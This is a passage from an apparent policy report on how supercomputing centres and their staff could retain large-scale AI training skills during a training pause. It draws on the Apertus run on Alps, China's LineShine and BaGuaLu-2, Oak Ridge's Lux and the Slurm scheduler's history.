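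The methods for finding faults should transfer more easily. Staff can test from one node up to the full system on any network, and can check whether a timeout came from a cable or from a node's memory. Foreman and colleagues also expect their spare-node method to work with other schedulers. Their launch software already starts the same training program on Intel, NVIDIA and AMD machines at several laboratories, which shows that the program is portable. But nobody has measured how quickly Aurora's network staff could diagnose faults on an InfiniBand or RoCE cluster. Oak Ridge's Lux, which uses Ethernet, may give some laboratory staff more direct practice.

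Simulated networks, like Meta's emulator, could give crews some practice during a pause. HPE ran its real management software against simulated switches to check that it could handle Aurora's 5,600 switches. Engineers would still need real hardware to learn how a damaged cable behaves under load.

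## Alps: a science centre trains a 70-billion-parameter language model

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano helped to train a 70-billion-parameter language model from start to finish on its own supercomputer, Alps. Neither Oak Ridge nor Argonne has reported doing this at that size. Alps has the same Slingshot network as Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, and its main accelerators are 10,752 NVIDIA GH200s in 2,688 nodes. It is well below exascale. It reached 0.434 exaflop/s and ranked seventh on the November 2024 TOP500 list, according to *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure* (Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess, 2025).

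CSCS and two Swiss universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released the model as Apertus in September 2025, along with an 8-billion-parameter version. Apertus is the closest available test of whether supercomputing skills transfer to AI training, but nobody designed it as a test and there was no second team for comparison.

### The training record

The figures below are for the larger model. Most come from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), and the duration comes from *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

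| Measure | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens |
| Accelerators | 2,048 at first, then 4,096 |
| Computation | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed on 4,096 accelerators | 723 tokens per second per accelerator |
| Accelerator time | About 6 million hours |
| Duration | About three months |
| Interruptions | No total published |

The 8-billion-parameter model used the same number of tokens. Pretraining of both models lasted from March to early August 2025.

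Dividing the total computation by the number of tokens gives about 450 billion operations per token. At 723 tokens a second, each accelerator performed about 325 trillion operations a second, a utilisation of 33%. Meta reached 38–43% with its largest Llama 3 model, and Oak Ridge reached 32–38% in short tests on Frontier. Apertus training was therefore somewhat less efficient than a leading commercial run, but it continued for months.

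The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime, loading the model and some slow running at the start. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run, with everything already set up, would take about 90 days on 4,096 accelerators. The calculation would take 59 days at full speed, so about a third of their estimate is overhead. Meta's Llama 3 cluster lost less than 10% of its time. The Swiss estimate may include a safety margin, but it suggests that running without interruption was still difficult at the end of the project.

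### A failure every two hours

*A Journey to Provide GH200* (Klein, Schulthess and colleagues, 2025) reports that in spring 2025 a training job on 512 nodes (2,048 accelerators) was failing about every two hours. At the failure rate Meta logged for Llama 3, a job of that size would fail about once every 25 hours. But Meta's training of an earlier model, OPT, was less reliable. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites records of more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 accelerators, a rate that would mean about one every four hours on 2,048.

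Many of the crashes on Alps came from a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in the wrong order. The error messages varied, but a few mentioned the same kernel function. The engineers found a short correction that Linux developers had published in April 2022, but HPE's operating system for Alps still used a kernel from 2021. CSCS put the corrected function into a small add-on and changed NVIDIA's driver to call it, which was quicker than replacing the kernel.

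Another bug made jobs slow and unpredictable. NVIDIA's driver could move frequently used data from the main processor's memory to the accelerator's, but this feature flooded some processor cores with interrupts. Engineers ran communication tests on different combinations of cores and saw the problem whenever a process used one of four particular cores. They switched the feature off until they could install a newer driver.

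After both repairs, the job ran from 30 April to 7 May without losing a node, and its one failure came from the scheduler's controller. Klein and colleagues put the new mean time between failures at about 24 hours. That figure apparently reflects jobs reaching their time limit, so the true one may have been higher. At Meta's rate, a job of this size would have been interrupted about six times that week.

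One good week is not much evidence, however. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the expected time between failures as "a few hours" in explaining their checkpoint schedule. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes, and say they chose this interval with the usual formula. But each checkpoint held up training for only a few seconds. With 5 seconds per checkpoint and 3 hours between failures, the formula gives an interval of about five and a half minutes. They may have chosen the longer interval to limit the load on the storage system, which the formula ignores.

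Klein and colleagues expected the repairs to shorten training by a month and save about 1 million Swiss francs. They also complained that several engineers had spent months investigating problems that newer software had already fixed. A team restarting after a long pause could have a harder time, because nobody would yet have found the bugs that large training jobs trigger on the newest chips.

Training jobs also ran out of memory on seemingly random nodes. On the GH200, Linux can use the accelerator's memory as well as the main processor's, and it sometimes filled the accelerator's memory with copies of recently read files and failed to remove them. CSCS added a check before each job that excluded any node with less than 90% of its accelerator memory free. The check was much like Oak Ridge's checknode script, but it could not stop the copies from building up again during a long job. NVIDIA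 later fixed the driver.

### Storage, containers and the network library

Early runs with identical settings processed tokens at very different speeds. After the worst driver and network problems, the main cause was the file system, which the training job shared with the centre's other users. Staff moved the 63 terabytes of training data to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and kept the checkpoints on hard disks, which are good enough for large files written in one go. They also moved some temporary program files into each node's own memory, because thousands of processes had been using the same copies and sometimes crashed.

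The storage problems came back when the team trained the smaller model. It processed almost ten times as many tokens per second on each accelerator, so it read data much faster even on fewer nodes. Coles and colleagues conclude that the right storage settings depend on a model's speed as well as on the size of its dataset. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it also overloaded the shared storage and temporarily reduced other users' access to it.

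The training program ran in a container, a package that contains a program and the libraries it needs. NVIDIA's container included a faulty compiler that occasionally crashed when a job started. The crash was hard to reproduce in small tests, but large jobs almost always failed to start. CSCS built its own container with a corrected compiler and later switched to a newer NVIDIA container.

If each node independently has a chance *p* of a fault at startup, the chance that at least one of *n* nodes has it, which is enough to stop the job, is

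1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each node has a 0.6% chance of causing a failure, a job on 256 nodes fails about 79% of the time. Coles and colleagues report almost exactly this pattern in reinforcement-learning software they later used, where a bug made roughly 78% of jobs on 256 nodes fail. The bug occurred because programs on the same node chose network ports at random and sometimes picked the same one. A developer who tested the software on one node would probably never have noticed it.

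The network software had problems at several levels. NVIDIA's communication library reaches Alps's Slingshot network through an Amazon plugin and then libfabric, and mismatched versions of the plugin and libfabric made collective operations unstable and restarts slow. Collective operations also slowed as jobs grew. Engineers from CSCS and its suppliers eventually found that libfabric was sending some control messages in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so the messages got stuck behind the data when the network was busy. The corrected libfabric is available to other centres. Knowledge of Slingshot's traffic classes was directly useful for training the language model.

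Staff also sped up the job by combining many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones, which reduced the time spent starting each exchange. They also used an NVIDIA setting that shifts some of each accelerator's power from its memory to its processing cores, because language-model training usually needs fast arithmetic more than fast memory.

### Habits that had to change

Supercomputer suppliers traditionally deliver the operating system, drivers, compilers and libraries as one bundle. Martinasso and colleagues explain that updates to bundles like HPE's used to arrive monthly or quarterly, could shut down the whole machine for hours or days, and forced scientists to rebuild and retest their programs. This suited machine-learning researchers poorly because their software changes constantly.

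CSCS had already started to move away from this model. It divides Alps into software-defined clusters, each with its own services and versions, and can move nodes between them by changing the nodes' labels and reconfiguring them. During the Apertus run, staff could update other users' clusters without changing the training nodes. They could also give the training job extra nodes when a deadline approached, or take some away when another project had priority.

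*Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes the other changes. Researchers brought their own containers instead of relying on programs the centre had installed. CSCS could build on the work it had done on containers for scientific computing since 2016. The centre also built tools to show users how hard their accelerators were actually working, because the standard measure can stay high while a program runs inefficiently.

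CSCS also had to change how it queued jobs. It raised the time limit for large jobs to 48 hours and reserved a group of nodes for them, including some spares. Each job queued the next one. A few minutes before a job's time ran out, the scheduler sent it a signal so that it could save a final checkpoint. According to the programme of ISC, a supercomputing conference, a single job could process up to 500 billion tokens. The full run therefore needed at least 30 jobs in a row.

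Users had also been keeping their own lists of nodes they did not trust. Schuppli and colleagues proposed a shared set of quick tests that a large job would run just before it started, such as checks of temperature, free memory and network speed. The results would go to the operations staff, who could repair the bad nodes for everyone. CSCS was still developing this service in April 2026.

Web crawling caused a less expected problem. Some researchers used the centre's very fast internet connection to check whether websites allowed AI crawlers, and internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every other science project at CSCS could have lost access to outside services. CSCS tightened its rules and monitoring.

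The adaptation took about two years. Swiss AI researchers got early access in 2023, and the large training job became stable around the end of April 2025. The first GH200 nodes arrived in January 2024, and the machine passed its acceptance tests in July, about nine months before the training run became stable. The staff had other work during those months, and preparing the model and data took up part of the time, so a team with no other duties might have been faster. But a government that counted only the time to install and accept a machine would underestimate how long a restart would take.

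### Who did the work

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list everyone who contributed to Apertus. Of the 16 people in the infrastructure group, 15 were from CSCS. The 12-person pretraining group had no one from CSCS, and neither did the 17-person core team, whose members came from EPFL and ETH Zurich. Apertus therefore shows that a mixed team could train a large model, but not that supercomputing staff could have done it alone.

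The university researchers designed the model, chose how to divide it among the accelerators, and wrote the scripts that started jobs and saved checkpoints. They also monitored how the model was learning and adjusted the training accordingly. While training the smaller model, for example, they switched to 8-bit numbers, which made training about 26% faster. After about 300 billion more tokens, the training error rose sharply, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and to 16-bit numbers.

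CSCS staff handled the storage, drivers and node faults, and sometimes worked on the model's code. The researchers had chosen an unusual mathematical function for the model's layers, and it would not compile with some versions of the container. CSCS engineers wrote a working replacement that made that part of the calculation about 20% faster. Staff who only ran the hardware could not have done this, but many science centres employ people who tune simulation code for accelerators, which is similar work.

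The suppliers, HPE and NVIDIA, were closely involved. CSCS (2026) credits a large team of its own that worked with both companies, and Coles and colleagues include three authors from HPE and one from NVIDIA. The training program was a modified version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, so even the university researchers did not have to work out large-scale parallelism from scratch.

By then CSCS had a machine-learning engineering team that could change the training nodes without help from the system engineers, which was unusual for a science centre. It was still fairly small, with 120 staff according to Di Maria (2024), in *Alps*. A centre of that size can evidently support a run on 4,096 accelerators if experienced model builders and helpful suppliers are available. After a long pause, the model builders would probably be harder to find than the suppliers.

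### Language models on other European machines

LUMI in Finland was one place below Alps in the TOP500 ranking given in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). It has the same AMD accelerators and network as Frontier. *FinGPT* (2023) describes Finnish-language models trained on LUMI using up to 192 nodes, or 768 accelerators. The researchers took software that another project had used to train BLOOM, a multilingual 176-billion-parameter model, and adapted it for AMD chips. Researchers later trained a 34-billion-parameter model on LUMI, and *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that the network was not a bottleneck.

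BLOOM, which researchers trained on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, has a more useful record of faults. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* reports that the 384 accelerators used for training had one or two failures a week on average. Per accelerator, that is between 1.5 and 3 times the rate of accelerator and memory faults in the Llama 3 log, though the two projects may have counted faults differently. Even at that rate, a crew would get little practice. There appears to be no published operating record from training a large language model on JUPITER, Europe's exascale machine.

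### What a run of this size leaves untested

Apertus 70B was far from the frontier, even though its training computation exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit in one set of draft pause agreements. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model, 5.6 times as much as Apertus 70B, and commercial clusters have grown a great deal since then. The two largest AI sites together have roughly 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Half of these, running at the utilisation Apertus achieved, could do all the arithmetic for Apertus 70B in under six hours.

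The team could also use simpler methods of recovery. At Meta's Llama 3 failure rate, 4,096 accelerators would have a fault about every 12 hours. If each restart took 10 minutes, the job would lose less than 2% of its time. CSCS did not need a method like the one Meta tested to keep most of a cluster training while one part restarts, so its engineers got no practice with one.

Power was also a smaller problem. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume 560 watts per GH200, or about 2.3 megawatts for 4,096 of them. Even if every accelerator had stopped at once, the change would have been far smaller than the swings of tens of megawatts that Meta saw. The disruption that Coles and colleagues mention came from a storm, which interrupted the lake-water cooling.

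The researchers had little chance to practise rescuing a failing run, because training of the larger model was stable, with no major loss spikes. The calculation produced an invalid number once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team reloaded a checkpoint and repeated the work. They had considered a mixture-of-experts design but rejected it because they did not think they had tested it enough, so they gained no experience with the uneven communication that such models need.

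Coles and colleagues found that much of the software for reinforcement learning on Alps had seen little use on large supercomputers, and some of the fixes they needed were not yet in any official release. Building one container could take 8 to 10 hours, so testing a small change could take a whole working day. By default, every accelerator loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from the shared file system. The engineers changed the software to read the model once and send it to the other accelerators over the network. Runs eventually lasted 18 to 24 hours without interruption, still much shorter than the months of pretraining.

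## LineShine: China's exascale machine without accelerators

Frontier, El Capitan, Aurora and Alps all rely on accelerators from American companies. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, uses no accelerators, and its processor and network are Chinese. It entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026.

*CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on LineShine, reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes. Each node has two 304-core LX2 processors, for a total of 13.8 million cores. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it. The LingQi network connects the nodes in a fat tree.

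Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits the machine to a team led by Professor Lu Yutong. Hardware work started in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), but the centre has not disclosed who made the processor. ITPro notes that one market-research firm calls it "Huawei's LX2". A physics paper, *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), lists the BiSheng compiler and the Hyper MPI communication library among the software used on LineShine. Both are Huawei products, which fits the attribution but doesn't prove it.

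### Why lower precision helps so little

LineShine scores 3.6 times as high on the mixed-precision benchmark as it does in double precision, a much smaller gain than the American exascale machines achieve. IT-Online, reprinting the June announcement, attributes the difference to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

Dongarra gives the LX2 processor's peak speed as 60.3 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, 120.6 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 241.2 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so 16-bit arithmetic can be at most four times as fast as 64-bit. LineShine achieved about 80% of its 64-bit peak on the double-precision benchmark and 72% of its 16-bit peak on the other, which makes its second score about 3.6 times its first (4 × 72/80).

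The LX2 has matrix units in every core, which Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) presents as built-in AI acceleration. However, these units gain less speed from using 16-bit numbers than AI chips do. One Chinese accelerator, for example, performs 32.7 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 470 trillion at 16 bits, more than 14 times as many.

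LineShine's 16-bit peak is about 11 exaflop/s, or roughly 11,000 H100-equivalents. That is two-thirds of the peak of the cluster Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. An LX2 draws 690 watts at full double-precision speed, about as much power as one of Meta's H100s, but has a quarter of the H100's 16-bit speed. To match the 4,096 accelerators that trained Apertus 70B, LineShine would need about 8,400 nodes, compared with 1,024 on Alps. Every collective operation would involve eight times as many nodes, any of which could fail.

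A government with enough accelerators would therefore have little reason to restart frontier training on LineShine, although an agreement based only on accelerator counts would not cover it. Tech Wire Asia (2026) also reports that experts caution that ranking first does not prove leadership in AI. In a restart, LineShine's staff would probably be more valuable than its computing power.

### Machines known from scientific papers

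China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Tech Wire Asia describes LineShine as China's return after three years without submissions, but Chinese engineers kept building large machines during that time, so these counts are a poor measure of China's experience with them.

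Two earlier machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, never appeared on the list. In 2021, Liu and colleagues described running a quantum circuit simulation on about 42 million cores of a new Sunway supercomputer. The same year, The Next Platform reported, citing an anonymous source, that both machines had passed one exaflop/s on the standard benchmark, but those scores remain unconfirmed.

In April 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues described a newer machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 accelerators in total, about as many as El Capitan. Zhou and colleagues call CNIS exascale but give no score on the standard benchmark. Its theoretical double-precision peak works out at 1.47 exaflop/s, so it would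 have to reach 68% of that peak on the benchmark to qualify as exascale. El Capitan reaches about 66% of its peak and LineShine 80%, so CNIS could either meet the threshold or miss it. In November, TOP500 reported no large Chinese system besides LineShine.

Papers also reveal smaller machines. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes ORISE, which has 28,344 accelerators and a theoretical peak of 0.2 exaflop/s. ORISE is far from exascale, but its staff maintain more accelerators than Meta used for Llama 3. The same paper lists a peak of 1.31 exaflop/s for a machine called Tecorigin, but that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so Tecorigin isn't exascale either.

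*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) dates LineShine's unveiling to April. In January, *Matrix-PIC* (2026) had already reported experiments on an "LS pilot system" with LX2 processors. The processor memory it describes matches LineShine's, so the pilot system was presumably a prototype.

Outsiders can learn about these machines because scientists want credit for using them. Dongarra counts 14 LineShine projects submitted for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, which reward achievements in supercomputing. A machine reserved for secret work would probably produce no such submissions. China therefore has at least as much skill with large machines as the papers show, and an estimate of its breakout time based on the TOP500 alone would start by underestimating that skill.

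### BaGuaLu and its successor

The best-known AI experiment on the new Sunway machine is BaGuaLu, published by Ma, He and colleagues in 2022. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on more than 37 million cores, at over one exaflop/s in mixed precision. They also reported that the system could handle 174 trillion parameters, a figure chosen for comparison with the number of synapses in a human brain.

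These were demonstrations of speed and capacity, and no finished model of either size appears to have followed. The parameter counts are also less impressive than they sound, because each token uses only a small share of the parameters. BaGuaLu showed that a Chinese team could spread one training job across a whole machine of Chinese chips, but not that the team could keep the job running for months.

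A successor, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026. It describes training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them used for each token, on 12,288 accelerators. The training reached 2.01 exaflop/s and a utilisation of about 35%, slightly below Meta's range for Llama 3. The paper does not name the machine or the chip's manufacturer. Each node has eight accelerators, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and a 16-bit peak of 480 trillion operations a second. These figures are almost the same as on CNIS, and the network bandwidth per node is the same. The two papers may describe the same family of chips, but this is a guess from the specifications, and the BaGuaLu-2 cluster may not belong to a science centre.

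Nobody would have learned about the engineering problem in BaGuaLu-2 by working on weather or weapons codes. In about 2.9% of training steps, an unusually large share of the tokens went to the same few experts. The load on those experts rose to as much as 2.6 times the average, and the accelerators that held them could run out of memory and crash the job. In a test on 512 accelerators, each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. If every spike caused a crash, restarts would take up about a third of the time.

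Always leaving memory free can prevent the crashes, but in the test this reduced utilisation from 30.0% to 24.6%. BaGuaLu-2 instead adjusts its memory use for each small batch. When space is short, it can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, move them to the main processor's memory, or store them with fewer bits. Across all the sizes tested, this made training 13–14% faster on average than with two existing systems. Zhai and colleagues measured only speed and stability, not the quality of the resulting models.

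Jidong Zhai of Tsinghua University is the only author on both BaGuaLu papers. He and two other BaGuaLu authors, Aohan Zeng and Jie Tang, also co-wrote the paper on GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter language model that the Chinese company now called Z.ai released in 2025. So some people have worked on both scientific supercomputers and commercial models. The author lists don't show how much each person's supercomputing experience helped with commercial models, or whether they mostly applied knowledge from commercial models to supercomputers.

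### Training on LineShine

No one appears to have published an account of training a large language model on LineShine. The closest example is the work by Zhou and colleagues, who trained neural networks to predict the forces between atoms. They trained a model with 1.09 billion parameters to completion, and it matched or came close to the best existing models on many tests, but it is unclear which machine they trained it on. The larger models, with 2.47 billion and 11.5 billion parameters, ran only in speed tests on LineShine and CNIS. The table gives the results for the largest model, with times for 1,000 steps calculated from the reported speeds and start-up times.

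| Measure | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20,480 | 5,632 |
| Speed while training (exaflop/s, 32-bit) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Utilisation while training | 24% | 36% |
| Speed including start-up (exaflop/s) | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Start-up time | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Time for 1,000 steps | about 2.5 hours | about 47 minutes |
| Largest batch (atomic structures) | about 15,000 | about 4,000 |

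If LineShine could hold its overall speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one set of draft pause agreements, in about 11 days, but the test lasted less than three hours. A long run would also lose time to restarts after failures. LineShine's failure rate is not public, but if it failed about every 80 minutes, as tests on Frontier suggested for that machine, 24-minute restarts would take up 30% of the time, before counting any repeated work.

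The claim that such machines cut training "from weeks to hours" is also unproven for the larger models. LineShine scaled at 90% efficiency when Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size along with the number of nodes. When they kept the batch size fixed, training ran only about four times as fast on eight times as many nodes. They also tested how batch size affected learning, using 1% of the data and batches of up to 4,096 structures, and the final energy error rose by less than 10%. The batch used on LineShine was almost four times as large as the largest in that test.

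Dongarra describes a longer run on most of LineShine, a search for new drugs that used 20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours. But its scheduler let fast AI tasks and slow simulations proceed separately, so the run did not give engineers practice in synchronous training.

### What engineers would have to learn again

Zhou and colleagues ran the same PyTorch-based training framework on both machines, which suggests that the overall design of a training job can move between very different chips. Most of the extra work was closer to the hardware. On accelerators, PyTorch can exchange data while it calculates, but its version for ordinary processors lacks the same mechanism, so the team had to build a substitute for LineShine. In each group of 38 cores, they assigned 32 to calculation, five to communication and one to the operating system.

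They also had to manage the LX2's two kinds of memory themselves. While the processor worked on one layer of the model, a separate copying engine fetched the next layer's data into the fast memory. These and other changes cut the time for a step of the largest model from 40.7 to 8.14 seconds in tests on an eighth of LineShine. On CNIS, the time fell from 7.71 to 2.66 seconds. An engineer moving to a cluster of accelerators could leave behind most of the LineShine-specific code but would need to learn the accelerators' memory limits and communication library. The habit of measuring where the time goes would still be useful.

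Working on CNIS would be better preparation for accelerator clusters than working on LineShine. CNIS's software is compatible with AMD's programming system and its network resembles InfiniBand, so its staff already use tools much like those on many AI clusters. LineShine's programmers would have more to learn, because they have worked on a processor that no AI company is known to use for training.

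LineShine's network staff may be better prepared for frontier AI training than its programmers. They already work with a fat tree, the network layout that Ultra Ethernet's designers focused on. The physics paper that lists the Huawei software also reports message passing over RoCE, which Meta used for Llama 3. But the LingQi equipment is proprietary, so experience with its error messages and management tools would help little elsewhere.

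Numerical precision is another gap. Zhou and colleagues used 32-bit numbers because their models need accurate forces. A team that had trained models only in 32-bit arithmetic would have little reason to watch for 16-bit rounding faults like the one at Argonne.

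## Lux: shared suppliers, software and staff

Oak Ridge opened Lux to scientific users in November 2026. The machine resembles a commercial AI cluster much more closely than LineShine does. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) estimates from the published speeds that Lux has about 504 nodes, each with eight AMD MI355X accelerators. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates Lux, gives its peak speed as 20 exaflop/s with 8-bit numbers. Chips of this kind usually run at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, so Lux has almost the same 16-bit peak as 22,680 nodes of LineShine. That is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of the capacity of the two largest AI sites.

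Each accelerator on Lux has its own 400-gigabit network card, which gives it about 50% more network bandwidth than an accelerator on Aurora. HPE built Lux with Juniper Ethernet switches instead of Slingshot, and OLCF lists the network as Ultra Ethernet. OLCF, which encountered Slingshot's early faults on Frontier, is now learning to run a kind of network that an AI company might also install.

Lux offers less practice with hardware faults than Frontier because it is smaller. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 log, a job on the whole of Lux would stop about twice a day, whereas tests on Frontier suggested a failure every 80 minutes. But Lux gave Oak Ridge a new machine to bring up. It was one of only 27 new systems on the November TOP500 list, where it ranked 14th. Oak Ridge had planned to deploy it in early 2026, but AMD still described it as under construction months later, so the work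 evidently took longer than expected.

Two programs assign work to the nodes. Slurm gives each job a set of nodes for a limited time, which is how most science centres allocate them. Kubernetes, which Google originally developed, keeps continuous services running, such as a model that answers users' questions, and restarts them if they fail. OLCF will adjust the division of nodes between the two according to demand. It warns that jobs may not be able to use the full machine because some nodes will run services permanently.

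OLCF expects Lux to deliver 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 79% of what 504 nodes would deliver running continuously. Half the hours go to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. The other half go to AMD, which helped pay for the machine. AMD will use some of its hours for development and testing and offer some to outside customers. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, understands that AMD pays Oak Ridge roughly what the hours cost to provide.

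### Slurm, from Livermore to the AI companies

Slurm began at Livermore in 2001, when the laboratory was considering a move from proprietary supercomputers to ordinary hardware and open-source software. The laboratory could not find a suitable open-source program for assigning nodes to jobs, so it wrote one and released it in 2002. *SLURM* (Jette and Auble, 2010) lists the original design goals, which included running on more than 10,000 nodes and moving easily between different machines. About two decades later, Frontier and El Capitan arrived with roughly that many nodes each.

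In 2010 Slurm's lead developers, Morris Jette and Danny Auble, founded SchedMD, which sells support for the software and says that more than 65% of TOP500 systems use it. SchedMD's customers include the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, according to heise online's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD*. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. OpenAI told them that it uses another method based on Google's technology, presumably Kubernetes. Lux's staff therefore practise with both approaches that AI companies are known to use.

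An engineer who spent a pause running weather models under Slurm could start and manage a training job with the same commands. The harder part of the work is finding the node that has stopped a job, which Slurm does not do by itself.

Science centres would also keep cluster software up to date. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026), a talk to supercomputer users, gives a schedule of one major version every six months, each supported for 18 months. An AI company that froze its cluster software for a three-year pause would end up about six versions behind, with no support for the last 18 months. It could then install a current version that others had already been running on large machines, but its private training code would have no outside users to keep it up to date.

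In December 2025, NVIDIA announced that it had bought Slurm's developer, SchedMD, which had about 40 employees. NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open-source and neutral between suppliers. Five AI and supercomputing specialists told Cherney and Nellis they worried that NVIDIA would subtly favour its own chips, for example by updating Slurm for them first. The AI specialists said that software from Bright Computing, which NVIDIA bought in 2022, now runs worse on other companies' chips unless users do extra work. NVIDIA denies this. Several other Slurm users had no immediate concerns.

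Lux runs Slurm on AMD accelerators, so it would be among the first machines harmed if the critics were right. Anyone may copy and continue Slurm's public code, but keeping it working on new machines would take skilled people, and many of the most experienced now work for NVIDIA. Livermore has built its own newer scheduler, Flux, which it could use instead, but most science centres have not built an alternative.

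### What HPE and AMD learn from science machines

HPE and AMD built El Capitan as well as Lux. At El Capitan's dedication in January 2025, their chief executives explained how the work helps their AI business. ServeTheHome's *They Let Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) paraphrases their answers. Antonio Neri of HPE said that the accelerators, networking, liquid cooling and power delivery carry over directly to AI clusters. Lisa Su of AMD called El Capitan further proof that the companies could operate at scale, since they had to make more than 40,000 accelerators reliable enough for simulations that can take months. Both companies sell AI systems, and ServeTheHome did not ask anyone independent.

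Lux is a partial test of Neri's claim, which looks stronger for cooling than for networking. Like El Capitan, Lux has liquid cooling and AMD accelerators, and it uses AMD's software. But HPE took the nodes from its ProLiant server range, not the Cray range it used for El Capitan, and connected them with Ethernet instead of Slingshot. If Slingshot experience carried over directly, HPE would have had less reason to choose Ethernet, though customers may prefer a network that several companies sell.

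El Capitan limits jobs to 24 hours, so a simulation that lasts for months normally runs as a long series of jobs. This also qualifies Su's point about reliability, because the hardware has to work for all that time but nobody has to keep one job running throughout.

Particular faults are the best evidence that suppliers learn from science centres. AMD found a firmware bug after engineers noticed slow communication on Frontier, and HPE and NVIDIA helped CSCS repair software on Alps during the Apertus project. AMD has half of Lux's hours, so it can look for such problems without waiting for a customer to report them. Jon Peddie Research describes Lux and its planned successor as a proving ground for designs that the companies can also sell commercially.

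This knowledge should last through a pause as long as the suppliers keep selling large machines. Orders for inference clusters and scientific supercomputers would give them a reason to keep the same engineers. A supplier's staff also see faults at many more sites than a laboratory's crew does. The suppliers might therefore be more useful in a restart than any single science centre, but they would have to divide their attention among all the companies restarting at once.

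### People who leave, and people who might return

Jette and Auble took their skills from Livermore to a private company, SchedMD, which Auble was still running when NVIDIA bought it. These are only two careers, and they are unusual because Livermore could keep using Slurm after the two men left. A laboratory that loses the engineer who knows why a certain group of nodes keeps failing may get nothing in return.

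National figures give little idea of how often that happens. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the programme draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff at the Department of Energy. They work in every field from particle physics to environmental clean-up, so only a small share can be running supercomputers. The Swiss centre that supported Apertus had 120 staff in total, and a guess from that one centre is that hundreds or low thousands of people do this work across all the American laboratories.

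More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left US federal jobs in 2025, according to an analysis by *Science* summarized in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* (2026). That was 14% of the number employed at the end of 2024. At 14 research agencies, 11 left for every one who joined, and the Department of Energy was among the worst affected.

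However, these numbers provide almost no evidence of how many people left for AI companies. Most of the departures were retirements or resignations, and the summary does not give the destinations. It also counts federal employees, while contractors employ most of the staff at the national laboratories. Many good system administrators have no doctorate. Measuring the loss of cluster engineers to AI companies would require each laboratory to publish its vacancies, how its pay compares with those companies' pay, and how many people leave to join them.

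An AI company that hires a laboratory engineer is spending its own money, so it probably expects the experience to be useful, though it may simply want a good programmer. A move before a pause adds to the number of people who have worked on both kinds of cluster, but a move to an inference team during a pause would take an engineer away from long synchronous jobs and leave the laboratory with one person fewer to teach the next crew.

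A pause might move some engineers from AI companies to government laboratories, but perhaps not many. Anthropic moved engineers to safety, security and monitoring teams during its delay in late 2026, so they did not need to look for work elsewhere. In a longer pause, AI companies would still need engineers for inference and could probably pay more than a government laboratory. The laboratories' main attraction would be the chance to keep working on very large computing jobs.

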